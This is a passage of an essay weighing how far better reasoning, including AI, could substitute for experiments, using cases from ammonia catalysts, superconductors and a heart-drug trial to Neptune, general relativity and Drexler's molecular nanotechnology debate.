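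Computers can now do some of the ranking that Mittasch could not. *Reaction-Network-Level Discovery of Ammonia Synthesis Catalysts via Ten-Million-Scale Generative Exploration* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to generate about 15 million surface structures for each of four molecules or fragments that form during the reaction. A second model estimated how strongly a selection of these surfaces would hold each molecule or fragment. The screening left 279 candidate materials, including some based on iron and ruthenium, which chemists already knew to work.

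A list like that would have been very useful in 1909. But Li and colleagues grouped together all structures made of the same elements, whatever their proportions, so a laboratory would still have to find a good recipe for each candidate. They checked some of the leading candidates with more exact calculations, but a laboratory would also need long runs in a reactor to see how long each candidate lasted.

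Mikek, Humphrey and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction and Screening of η-carbide-type Nitrides for Ammonia Synthesis*, screened for compounds that could give up nitrogen to form ammonia and then take in more. They began with a compound of cobalt, molybdenum and nitrogen that other chemists had already taken through the full cycle in a laboratory. They used it to work out which energy difference to calculate for the other compounds, and recommended several, including two that contain tungsten. Chemists can't assume that related compounds will behave alike. When other researchers replaced the cobalt with iron, they failed to produce the nitrogen-poor form that the cycle needs.

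### A ceramic that should not have worked

Superconductors lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. By 1986 physicists had a very successful explanation, BCS theory, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. No one had seen superconductivity above about 23 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and many physicists doubted that vibrations could produce it much above 30.

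In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, reported signs of superconductivity at around 30 kelvin in a ceramic of barium, lanthanum, copper and oxygen. This was surprising partly because most ceramics hardly conduct electricity. Early the next year, other researchers found superconductivity above 90 kelvin in a related material, and later copper oxides were superconducting above 130 kelvin.

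Bednorz and Müller looked at oxides because they suspected that in some of them the electrons interact unusually strongly with the crystal. They spent more than two years on oxides mainly of nickel, without success. Then Bednorz read a paper by French chemists who had made an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper and found that it conducted like a metal. The chemists had measured it only down to about −100°C (173 kelvin).

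So the literature already described a promising material, but not how it behaved near 30 kelvin. A reasoner who had read everything might have skipped the nickel oxides, or suggested cooling every oxide known to conduct like a metal, but somebody would still have had to do the cooling. Skipping that step too would have required a theory that predicted the result.

Physicists still don't agree on such a theory. Bathinda (2026), in *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors*, describes three main schools of thought about the copper oxides and reports growing support for the idea that repulsion between electrons causes the superconductivity. Hiroi (2026), in *Introduction to High-Temperature Superconductivity for Solid State Chemists*, calls the understanding "still fragmented" but expects the explanation to turn out fairly simple. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used language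 models to score highly cited papers on high-temperature superconductors, not just the copper oxides, for their support of nine possible mechanisms. It found 5,446 papers that supported at least one mechanism, and these gave some support to nearly two on average.

New explanations of high-temperature superconductivity keep appearing. *Microscopic mechanism of high-temperature superconductivity revealed by ab initio studies* (2026) offers one based on calculations for a copper oxide that contains mercury. *Condensation mechanism of high-Tc cuprates* (2026) offers another, based on what it calls pairon excitations.

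This long dispute gives some support to people who expect a lot from intelligence. Physicists know the basic equation for the electrons and have 40 years of measurements, so they may only need a better idea or a better way to calculate. If so, a much better reasoner could find the explanation without another experiment. Predicting the 1986 discovery would have been considerably harder, because the reasoner would have had to solve the same problem without the measurements that followed.

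### Heart drugs that raised deaths

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. They also had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in 1987. It enrolled patients who had survived a heart attack six days to two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Before the main comparison, the investigators checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats. They then gave 755 patients one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 a placebo.

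They stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for ten months on average. By then 63 of the patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 of those on the placebo (3.5 per cent). *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* says that the drugs raised the risk of death 2.5-fold and the risk of death from an irregular heartbeat 3.6-fold, ratios that apparently come from a preliminary report. The final counts give about 2.4 for all deaths and 2.6 for those from irregular heartbeats (43 against 16).

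The drugs had suppressed the extra beats as intended, but the mistake was assuming that this would prevent deaths. Extra beats can be a sign of a damaged heart without causing the patient's death, another example of confounding. The drugs could also cause dangerous heart rhythms. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the extra deaths to the scars and poor blood supply that remained after the heart attacks.

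*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm problems, particularly in people with heart disease. A careful reasoner could have argued from these data that the drug might do more harm than good. But the data didn't show how the danger compared with the hoped-for benefit. Finding that out required comparing death rates in similar patients with and without the drug.

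Better reasoning might therefore have led to an earlier trial, but probably could not have replaced it. In hindsight, the trial could have been smaller. With death rates of 8.3 and 3.5 per cent, the standard formula shows that about 370 patients in each group, roughly half the actual number, would have given an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But nobody knew those rates in advance, and patients in a smaller trial would still have had to take the drugs for months. The investigators went on to test a third drug, moricizine, and stopped that part of the trial in 1992 because the drug also appeared harmful. A better reasoner might have been more suspicious of moricizine after the first result.

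Computation might help more today. Researchers have simulated heart tissue in which flecainide triggers dangerous rhythms. But they built the model long after the trial and knew its result, so the simulation is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand.

Doctors then drew conclusions about patients the trial had not studied. Guidelines came to advise against flecainide for people with many other kinds of heart disease, although *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* says there were no direct data to support this. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that many patients were switched to other drugs with serious side effects of their own. Caution was understandable after so many deaths, but it too relied on reasoning nobody had tested in those patients.

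### Counting discoveries instead of choosing them

Four cases can't show how often experiments are decisive, so some researchers have tried to count. One study covered the Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine from 1991 to 2011. Based on the prize citations and press releases, it classed 63 contributions as mainly methods and 14 as mainly theories. Physics had the largest share of theories, with 8 out of 28. But 29 per cent of the contributions classed as methods relied on existing methods, so that category includes more than the invention of new instruments.

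Alexander Krauss, who studies how science advances, has collected data on more than 500 Nobel-winning discoveries. Such Science's *Is the Scientific Method as Crucial as We Believe?* reports that every discovery Krauss analysed required sophisticated methods or instruments. This finding can't show how much of science depends on physical experiments, because Krauss's tools include statistical methods as well as particle accelerators. *How nobel-prize breakthroughs in economics emerge and the field's influential empirical methods* also counts game theory, which is mathematics, as a method.

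Nobel Prizes are also a biased sample, because the committees usually wait until experiments have confirmed a theory. Peter Higgs predicted a new particle in 1964 but did not share a prize for it until 2013, the year after physicists announced they had found it. A correct theory that nobody has tested would probably not appear in the count.

Individual cases have a similar problem, because people usually choose them to support a view they already hold. The four above support the view that experiments are necessary, but someone who disagrees could choose general relativity or Neptune, which astronomers found by calculation. Historians also can't count the answers that remain unnoticed in old data, so experiments look more necessary than they are. When people forget confident predictions that failed, reasoning looks more reliable than it is.

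A more basic limitation is that even a perfectly fair sample would include only human scientists. The Wrights, Mittasch's team, Bednorz and Müller, and the heart doctors all learned something decisive from experiments, but a better reasoner might not have needed the same ones. The Wrights' tests look the easiest to replace, because other people derived much of the theory on paper within 20 years. The heart trial looks the hardest, because it measured death rates that nobody had recorded. For the superconductor, a fair test would be to give a reasoner everything published by the end of 1985, and nothing later, and see whether it suggested cooling the French chemists' ceramic.

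## Discoveries led by theory or by rereading old data

### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s Uranus was 50 to 100 arcseconds from its predicted position, at most about an eighteenth of the width of the full Moon. Either Newton's law of gravity was slightly wrong that far from the Sun, or something unseen was pulling on Uranus. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed Newton's law was right, calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and presented the position in Paris on 31 August 1846. Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest looked for the planet from Berlin on 23 September. According to the American Physical Society, they found Neptune in less than an hour, within one degree of the predicted place.

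Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune was a triumph of reasoning, but it relied on a lot of measurement. He had more than 60 years of regular observations of Uranus, plus scattered sightings back to 1690 by astronomers who mistook it for a star. The search was quick because the Berlin observatory had a new chart of that part of the sky, so observers could identify Neptune as a point of light that wasn't on the chart.

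Le Verrier was also only partly right. He put the planet's average distance from the Sun at 36 times the Earth's, and its year at 217 Earth years. The true figures are 30 and 165, and Neptune has about half the mass he estimated. A heavy, distant planet pulls on Uranus in much the same way as a lighter, closer one, so he could work out the planet's direction from the data much more accurately than its distance.

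Correcting Neptune's orbit required more observations, and these already existed in old records. In 1847 the American astronomer Sears Walker found that a French catalogue listed Neptune as a star seen on two nights in May 1795, with a note that the entry was doubtful because the star seemed to have moved. Walker used those positions to calculate that Neptune takes 166 Earth years to orbit the Sun. Without old sightings, astronomers would have had to wait until the 1890s for observations covering as many years.

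Le Verrier then studied Mercury. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slightly faster than the pull of the known planets can explain. According to *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (Constantin, 2011), he used 13 of Mercury's passages across the face of the Sun between 1661 and 1848, and 397 other observations from Paris. Le Verrier calculated an unexplained drift of 38 arcseconds a century, compared with the modern figure of 43. Constantin gets 42.8 from the Paris observations with a better statistical method, but he already knew the answer.

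In 1859 Le Verrier again chose unseen matter over a different law of gravity, proposing one or more small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) recounts that an amateur astronomer, Lescarbault, wrote to him that December to report seeing a planet cross the Sun in March. Le Verrier named the planet Vulcan and searched for it without success. Other people reported sightings, and astronomers were still looking for it during eclipses in 1908.

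Better calculation could have ruled out some versions of Vulcan. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that a planet with a seventeenth of Mercury's mass could not cause the drift. To cause it, a planet would need 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and people might have seen such a planet since antiquity. But a belt of small bodies would have been much harder to rule out by calculation alone. The inference to Vulcan was about as sound as the one that led to Neptune, whose discovery made Vulcan more plausible. Astronomers learned by looking that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not.

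*The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) describes another possible explanation of Mercury's orbit, Asaph Hall's proposal that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. If the exponent is 2 + δ, the closest point of a nearly circular orbit moves forward by about 180 × δ degrees on each circuit. Mercury makes 415 circuits a century, which gives the missing 43 arcseconds. The same exponent would add about 139 arcseconds a century for the Moon. Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled that out in 1903, so analysis of existing observations eliminated Hall's law without a new experiment.

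### What Einstein had to go on

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) stresses that the data gave Einstein little reason to seek a new theory of gravity. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers attributed it to an unseen planet, Vulcan. Einstein started from the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable, which requires all objects to fall at the same rate. Experiments had confirmed this to one part in a billion, compared with one part in a thousand in Newton's day. He also relied on earlier work on light and electromagnetism. So he needed few facts, but some of them had been measured far more precisely than a film of a falling apple would allow.

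In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft theory. Zahavy recounts that they had come close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak.

*Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes how Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested the draft theory by calculating the motion of Mercury's perihelion. They first got 1,821 arcseconds a century, because they had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large. The theory actually predicted 18, less than half of what they needed. Einstein didn't publicize the result and kept working on the theory. Janssen and Renn consider this perfectly rational, since the shortfall was disappointing but did not refute the draft.

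Gunnar Nordström's rival theory did not explain Mercury's orbit either. According to Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, nobody could choose between the two theories on empirical grounds. In the spring of 1915 Einstein told a critic that he was more convinced than ever that his draft theory was correct, but by the autumn he had found errors in his reasoning and dropped it. On 18 November he reported that his new equations gave 43 arcseconds for the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. The observed value was 45, give or take 5.

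In 1952 Einstein wrote that his equations of general relativity would be convincing even without the evidence from Mercury's orbit, the bending of light or gravitational redshift. He may have been right, but in early 1915 he had felt much the same about an earlier set of equations that turned out to be wrong.

### How strong the evidence from Mercury was

Yudkowsky and Soares think Mercury's known drift was enough to establish Einstein's theory without new observations. Weinstein discusses a related puzzle in philosophy. In Bayesian updating, a fact that is already known has probability 1, so it seems unable to change the odds of any theory. Bas van Fraassen answered that physicists learned a new fact in 1915, that the theory implied the drift. This seems right, and it supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because working out what a theory implies about old data takes only thought.

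New predictions are still valuable because a theorist who knows the answer can adjust a theory until it fits. Einstein had hoped to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit since 1907, but his final equations contained no number he could tune to get the observed 43 arcseconds per century.

The evidence was also weaker than it looks because Newton's defenders could explain the drift with unseen matter. If such matter was equally likely to produce any drift from 0 to 100 arcseconds, and the measurement of 45 had a standard error of 5, the likelihood ratio was only about 7 to 1 in Einstein's favour. The failed searches for Vulcan strengthened his case by making a large amount of hidden matter less likely, but those searches were new observations. They also did not rule out thin dust near the Sun, which the astronomer Hugo von Seeliger had proposed as the cause.

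### Whether waiting for the eclipse held anything up

Astronomers could check the other predicted effect, the bending of starlight near the Sun, by photographing stars during a total eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It* that this test took eight years and that the wait did not hold up any real progress.

Einstein predicted in 1911 that light grazing the Sun would bend by 0.875 arcseconds, eight years before the bending was measured at the eclipse of May 1919. Will (2014) explains in *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* that Newton's theory gives the same value for a particle moving at the speed of light. General relativity doubles it to 1.75 arcseconds because the Sun also curves space. Einstein realised this only in November 1915, so the finished theory preceded the eclipse by three and a half years.

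Astronomers tried to test the earlier value. *The first attempts to measure light deflection by the Sun* (2020) describes expeditions to Brazil in 1912 and to Russia and Crimea in 1914. Rain spoiled the 1912 attempt, and war and clouds spoiled those in 1914. Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* suggests these failures were perhaps fortunate, because Einstein later changed his prediction.

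The failure of the early eclipse expeditions may have been lucky for Einstein's reputation, but a good measurement would have helped physicists. It would have shown a deflection near 1.75 arcseconds. With an error as small as the best one from 1919, that result would have ruled out both Einstein's draft theory, which predicted about half as much, and Nordström's, which predicted no bending. Einstein might have ignored it, as he ignored the draft theory's incorrect figure of 18 arcseconds per century for Mercury's orbit. A better mathematician might also have avoided the mistake of 1913 without eclipse data. But careful thinkers could not have recognised the correct theory before November 1915, because it did not yet exist.

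Yudkowsky and Soares's account of the years after that is better supported. Physicists developed the theory further without waiting for the 1919 eclipse. Karl Schwarzschild sent Einstein an exact solution of the equations within weeks. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916 and applied the theory to the whole universe in 1917.

Still, the evidence available in early 1919 was mixed. Einstein's theory predicts that gravity shifts the colours in sunlight slightly towards red, but in 1917 an observatory in California reported no such shift. Further analysis of existing photographs led people away from the truth. *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020) mentions that several observatories re-examined old eclipse photographs for signs that gravity bends light. Will reports that Lick Observatory astronomers found none in photographs from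 1900 and 1918. According to *The Legacy of Einstein's Eclipse, Gravitational Lensing* (2019), the 1918 measurements at first seemed to definitely rule out Einstein's value for the bending.

In 1919 British astronomers measured the Sun's deflection of starlight as 1.60 ± 0.31 arcseconds on Príncipe and 1.98 ± 0.12 at Sobral in Brazil. The Sobral figure is a little higher than general relativity predicts, but it is about nine standard errors from half the predicted value. Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, finds that this result forced physicists to take the theory seriously, though theorists also counted its explanation of Mercury's orbit as strong evidence.

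Even then, the two tests together did not single out Einstein's theory. In 1922 Alfred North Whitehead published a rival theory that correctly predicted the bending of light and Mercury's orbit, but predicted no shift in the colour of light. Telling the theories apart required measuring that shift, which physicists first did reliably in 1960, using gamma rays sent up and down a tower at Harvard.

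Scientific interest in the theory declined from the 1920s until the 1960s, when better instruments and new astronomical discoveries revived it. Will thinks the decline was partly due to a lack of decisive tests. If he is right, a shortage of measurements held the field back for decades rather than eight years.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a faster-thinking civilisation could have found quicker tests, such as observing the effects of black holes or putting clocks on satellites. Both would have required telescopes or rockets that nobody had in 1915. The Harvard experiment supports their argument better. It relied on a very precise gamma-ray technique that Rudolf Mössbauer discovered in the late 1950s, but Willis Lamb had worked out much of the underlying theory in 1939, so a better reasoner might have thought of the experiment years earlier.

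### Why physicists built a machine to find the Higgs boson

Some predictions took much longer to confirm. Lemos (2019), in *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity*, notes that nobody detected gravitational waves directly until 2015. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, part of an explanation of why some particles have mass, in 1964 and detected it in 2012.

Before the Higgs boson was found, most physicists expected it to exist, because the theory around it had correctly predicted other particles. But the theory did not predict its mass. From precise measurements of other particles, physicists could calculate that it probably weighed less than about 150 GeV (a proton weighs about 1 GeV). Earlier searches had ruled out anything below 114 GeV. Physicists found it at 125 GeV using the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva.

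The collider was worth building even for people who doubted the prediction, because either result would teach physicists something. Calculations showed that without a Higgs boson, something else had to appear at roughly the energies the machine could reach, or the theory would give some collisions a probability above 1. Many theorists also expected the machine to find the extra particles predicted by supersymmetry, an elegant extension of the theory. It has not found any, so they were apparently wrong about supersymmetry despite being right about the Higgs boson.

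Some of the 48-year wait was avoidable. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a larger collider in Texas that might have found the boson about a decade sooner.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In Raynaud's disease, cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers clamp shut. In 1986 Don Swanson, who taught at a library school in Chicago, noticed that researchers studying fish oil had reported that it made blood flow more easily, while those studying Raynaud's had reported that patients' blood flowed poorly. The two groups did not cite each other. Swanson combined their findings and suggested that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, which he says nobody had proposed before.

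*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial in which 32 patients took fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks, the typical time before an attack in the cold had risen from 31 to 47 minutes in the fish-oil group. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, 5 of 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks in the tests, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease did not benefit.

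*Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989), a letter to a journal, cites an early report of the trial as support for Swanson's method. The citation is fair, but the trial was small. The trial report gives a p-value of 0.05 for the difference between 5 of 11 and 1 of 9. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for such small numbers, gives about 0.16, so chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. It is also unclear whether Swanson's earlier paper prompted the trial. The doctors had their own medical reason for trying fish oil and may have had the idea independently.

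Swanson nevertheless made his discovery by reading published papers rather than by working in a laboratory, and an AI could look for similar links across millions of papers. But he relied on experiments that other people had already done, and patients still had to take the capsules to test his idea. Nobody knows how many equally plausible links would fail a trial.

### Amodei's argument from late discoveries

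Amodei thinks that biology is full of overdue discoveries. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of its progress. He believes that having many more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more. A tiny number of people make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy searching. Many discoveries also came years later than they could have, and successful projects were often cheap or began as afterthoughts.

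His main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. He says people had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise what they could do with it.

The history fits his argument less well than that suggests. In 1987 Japanese researchers reported a strange pattern of repeated DNA whose purpose they did not know. In 2005 Francisco Mojica and colleagues published a comparison of known DNA with about 4,500 of the short sequences found between such repeats. Only 88 matched anything, and about two-thirds of those matched viruses or similar invaders, which suggested a defence system. This discovery also came from existing data, but no one could have made it in 1987 because the databases held far too little viral DNA.

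Experiments in 2007 confirmed that the CRISPR system protects bacteria. The next year, Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that it targets DNA and pointed out that it could be useful outside bacteria. That idea therefore came about a year after the confirmation, rather than 25 years. Researchers then had to find the missing parts of the mechanism, including an RNA molecule reported in 2011, before Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues showed in 2012 how to aim the cutting enzyme at a chosen sequence. Better thinkers could probably have shortened this process, for instance by guessing sooner what the repeats were for, but they would still have needed most of the experiments.

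Repeat discoverers are also ambiguous evidence of talent. If 10,000 equally talented researchers make 100 major discoveries between them, and all have the same chance, the expected number of pairs of discoveries by the same person is about 0.5. If 100 of the researchers have laboratories that make them 100 times as likely as the others to make each discovery, the expected number rises to more than 12, with no difference in talent. Early success also attracts money and good students, so a lucky first discovery can make a second more likely.

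Amodei's point about cheap projects partly answers this, because money can't have been the main obstacle to a discovery that cost little. But a cheap project may still depend on expensive tools that other people built, as Mojica's depended on DNA sequencing. A better test would follow successful scientists who moved to poorer laboratories, and the people who took over their old ones. If skill matters most, the discoveries should mostly move with the scientists. Amodei offers no data of this kind and relies partly on his own experience as a biologist.

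## Designing on paper what nobody can yet build

Le Verrier used known physics to work out where an unseen planet had to be. Engineers can use the same physics to work out what people could build, including things nobody has the tools to make yet. The American engineer Eric Drexler named this exploratory engineering. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains that such designs lead only to an understanding of what a future manufacturer could produce, not to a product as in ordinary engineering.

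Nobody can test such a design, so the engineer has to leave room for mistakes. If a strut must carry one tonne, the engineer can make it thick enough to carry ten, so that even a large error in the calculation does no harm. A company would struggle to sell anything so heavy and wasteful, but an exploratory engineer only wants to show that some version would work, and leaves open how anyone would make it.

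### Rockets and relay satellites

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI cites two successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one got to space. His equation is:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass once the fuel is gone)

Escaping the Earth takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres a second. Liquid hydrogen burned with liquid oxygen leaves a rocket at about 4.5 kilometres a second, so the rocket must weigh e^(11.2/4.5), or about 12, times as much at launch as at the end. That makes it 92 per cent fuel, which is difficult but possible. Gunpowder exhaust moves at roughly 1 kilometre a second, which gives a ratio of e^11.2, or about 73,000, so a rocket would need about 73 tonnes of gunpowder for each kilogram it delivered, even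 without air resistance.

With a difference that large, Tsiolkovsky didn't need very accurate inputs. Using this method to rule things out is riskier. Gunpowder is hopeless, but chemists later invented much better solid fuels, and rockets that burn only these have put satellites into orbit.

Epoch AI's other example is the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed in 1945 that three satellites could relay radio and telephone signals around nearly the whole world. Each would orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so stays over the same spot. The first satellite in such an orbit went up 19 years later. Clarke was right that the satellites were possible, but he wrongly expected people to live on board, partly to replace burnt-out radio valves.

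Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples to make its point, and that the record might look far worse if we could see all the failed attempts. The two cases were also unusually simple, because one well-tested law determined the outcome of each.

A correct design can still be far from a working device. The physics may allow a device that no sequence of steps can produce from existing tools, or one that can be built only after many failed prototypes. Tsiolkovsky showed that the physics allowed space rockets. Robert Goddard first flew a liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, and it rose about 12 metres. The first two launches of the V-2, the German missile that later became the first rocket in space, failed.

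### Drexler's molecular factories

The strongest claims for what intelligence alone can do rest on molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things by placing molecules precisely. In the story Kelly attacked, an AI builds such machines within days using mail-order proteins. That could happen only if physics allows the machines, a route to building them exists, and almost nothing fails.

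Drexler made the main case for the physics in *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book based on his doctoral thesis. The book begins with physical principles such as vibration, errors and energy loss, then moves on to components and whole systems. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. In the factories Drexler proposed, tiny conveyors and arms would bring reactive molecules together only at the chosen spot, which should prevent most unwanted reactions.

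Heat makes everything this small jiggle, so a molecule may end up in the wrong place. The jiggle is typically about √(k_B T/k), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and k is the stiffness of whatever holds the molecule. At room temperature, with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this is about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart. If a placement fails when the molecule is more than 0.1 nanometres off along one axis, roughly one placement in a million will fail. Doubling the stiffness cuts that to about four in a trillion. The extra stiffness provides the same kind of safety margin as the thick strut, which is why Drexler's followers prefer stiff, diamond-like materials.

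Small machines can also work fast, because an arm a millionth as long, moving at the same speed, finishes each movement in a millionth of the time. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether any of this is feasible. It lists a claim from Drexler's book that such a system could double its own productive capital in under 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. At that rate, one gram of machinery would become a tonne after 20 doublings, in less than two and a half days, so almost all the time needed to make a tonne would go into making the first gram.

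### Smalley's chemical objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, wrote in his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* that such robots would "never" arrive.

Smalley had two objections. To control a reaction, a machine would need "fingers" to hold every atom near the site, but the fingers are themselves made of atoms, so they would not all fit. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom that bonds to a tool may not come off. Drexler replied in an open letter, and *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the exchange that followed. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machines) do, and the atoms in a molecule are already held in place by their neighbours.

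Smalley objected that enzymes, as far as he knew, work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel, silicon or most of the other materials of modern technology. He wanted Drexler to describe any equally precise chemistry that worked without water, since chemists had not found one in centuries.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without water, and he argued that controlling the positions of the molecules would add precision. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction, but rarely the one you want. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

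Drexler had the stronger argument about water. Some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water, and in a 2004 letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. Smalley's point about the short list is much stronger, because nobody knew how long the list was and Drexler's main evidence came from theory and calculation. But Smalley also went too far when he took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that the idea could not work, since by that standard Tsiolkovsky would have been wrong in 1903.

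Living cells show that physics allows molecular machines that build more molecular machines. It is still unknown whether physics also allows a dry, stiff and much more versatile kind.

### Looking for a route

In the same exchange, Drexler accepted that building a nanofactory would take a "multistage systems engineering effort". He suggested starting with molecular machines that assemble themselves in liquid, using them to gain some control over where reactions happen, and then using that control to build better machines. *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) had already proposed designing new proteins as the first step.

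Biochemists can now do that, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Other researchers have folded DNA into boxes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. A British team made a molecular arm that picks up another molecule and puts it down elsewhere when the liquid's acidity changes. These are real advances, but most use wet, floppy materials. Muireall, a commenter on one review of the field, points out that without stiff parts, each step succeeds only some of the time, and the designer needs extra machinery for repair and recycling, as in a cell.

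Direct assembly has gone more slowly. In work published in 1990, IBM researchers used the tip of a microscope to spell out their company's name in 35 xenon atoms. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who does this kind of work, said 33 years later that nobody had yet used such a tip to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Researchers mostly slide atoms across a surface, because picking one up and reliably dropping it is much harder. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) still describes the field as at an early stage, with a literature often dominated by older, speculative papers.

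Supporters expected much faster progress. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that the technology would arrive by 2010, and reported that Drexler's ballpark date, as of 1995, was 2015. It is hard to say how much of the delay is due to the problem's difficulty. Hilton (2022), in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, notes that the field has received relatively little investment, and a field with few researchers would move slowly even if the problem were tractable.

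### How many prototypes would fail

The best evidence on failed attempts comes from *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) by titotal, the physicist who wrote the reply about the falling apple. It follows the Nanofactory Collaboration, which set out in the early 2000s to build diamond structures by mechanically placing atoms and hoped to sell working nanofactories by 2030.

Almost everyone in the group worked on theory. One of their papers simulated a tool meant to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In the simulation, the better of two versions of the tool pulled the atoms back off four times out of five. In a later paper's more advanced simulation, the tool succeeded every time. titotal finds that result suspicious, though a commenter suggests a physical reason it could be right. Nobody can calculate such reactions exactly, so finding out whether the tool worked required an experiment.

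Moriarty's team, the only experimenters in the project, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images. The microscope needs an extremely sharp tip to image single atoms. On silicon, researchers can restore a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. The team changed to silicon, where it operated an atomic-scale switch by mechanical force. titotal could find hardly any work on the diamond approach after 2013. Years of calculations about the best tool were of little practical use, because nobody could see well enough to tell whether a tool had worked.

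titotal guesses that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. Commenters on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the copy of the review on LessWrong, objected that this concerns human researchers and says little about a superintelligence. One also reported that two or three private companies were still pursuing the idea. titotal answered that physical difficulties are exactly what anyone should look at when judging whether an AI could do something.

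Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, made the most useful reply. He asks whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years, and divides what they would need into clever ideas, computing and experiments. He expects ideas to be plentiful, but is unsure whether computing or experimental data would run short. He guesses that they would have about a 50 per cent chance of building some very powerful nanofactory, but only about a 5 per cent chance of building one made of diamond-like material. titotal expects experiments to be the bottleneck, because human laboratory staff are slow and an automated laboratory would probably take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo thinks the laboratory might take less than a year. Both sides' numbers are guesses, as Kokotajlo says. Yudkowsky broadly endorsed Kokotajlo's reply and said he now mostly avoids the word "diamondoid".

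The ten months on diamond are weak evidence about what is possible, since one small team tried one material, but better evidence that unexpected problems turn up at the first step. Suppose a route has 50 steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of working at the first attempt. The chance that all 50 do is about 0.5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of completing the route without a failure, the planner would need to be 99.9 per cent sure of every step. But a planner who can test each step, and try again with the same odds, needs only about 56 attempts on average, or 100 if each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of working.

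So greater intelligence could cut nearly half of the attempts in this example, but even a perfect planner would still need 50, one after another if the steps are serial. Each attempt might take hours for chemistry under a microscope, or years if it needs a new instrument.

### Epoch AI's proposal

Epoch AI published its essay in July 2026 because it thought people had studied how capable AI might become but had neglected how hard particular technologies are to develop. It proposes a research method with three steps:

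1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
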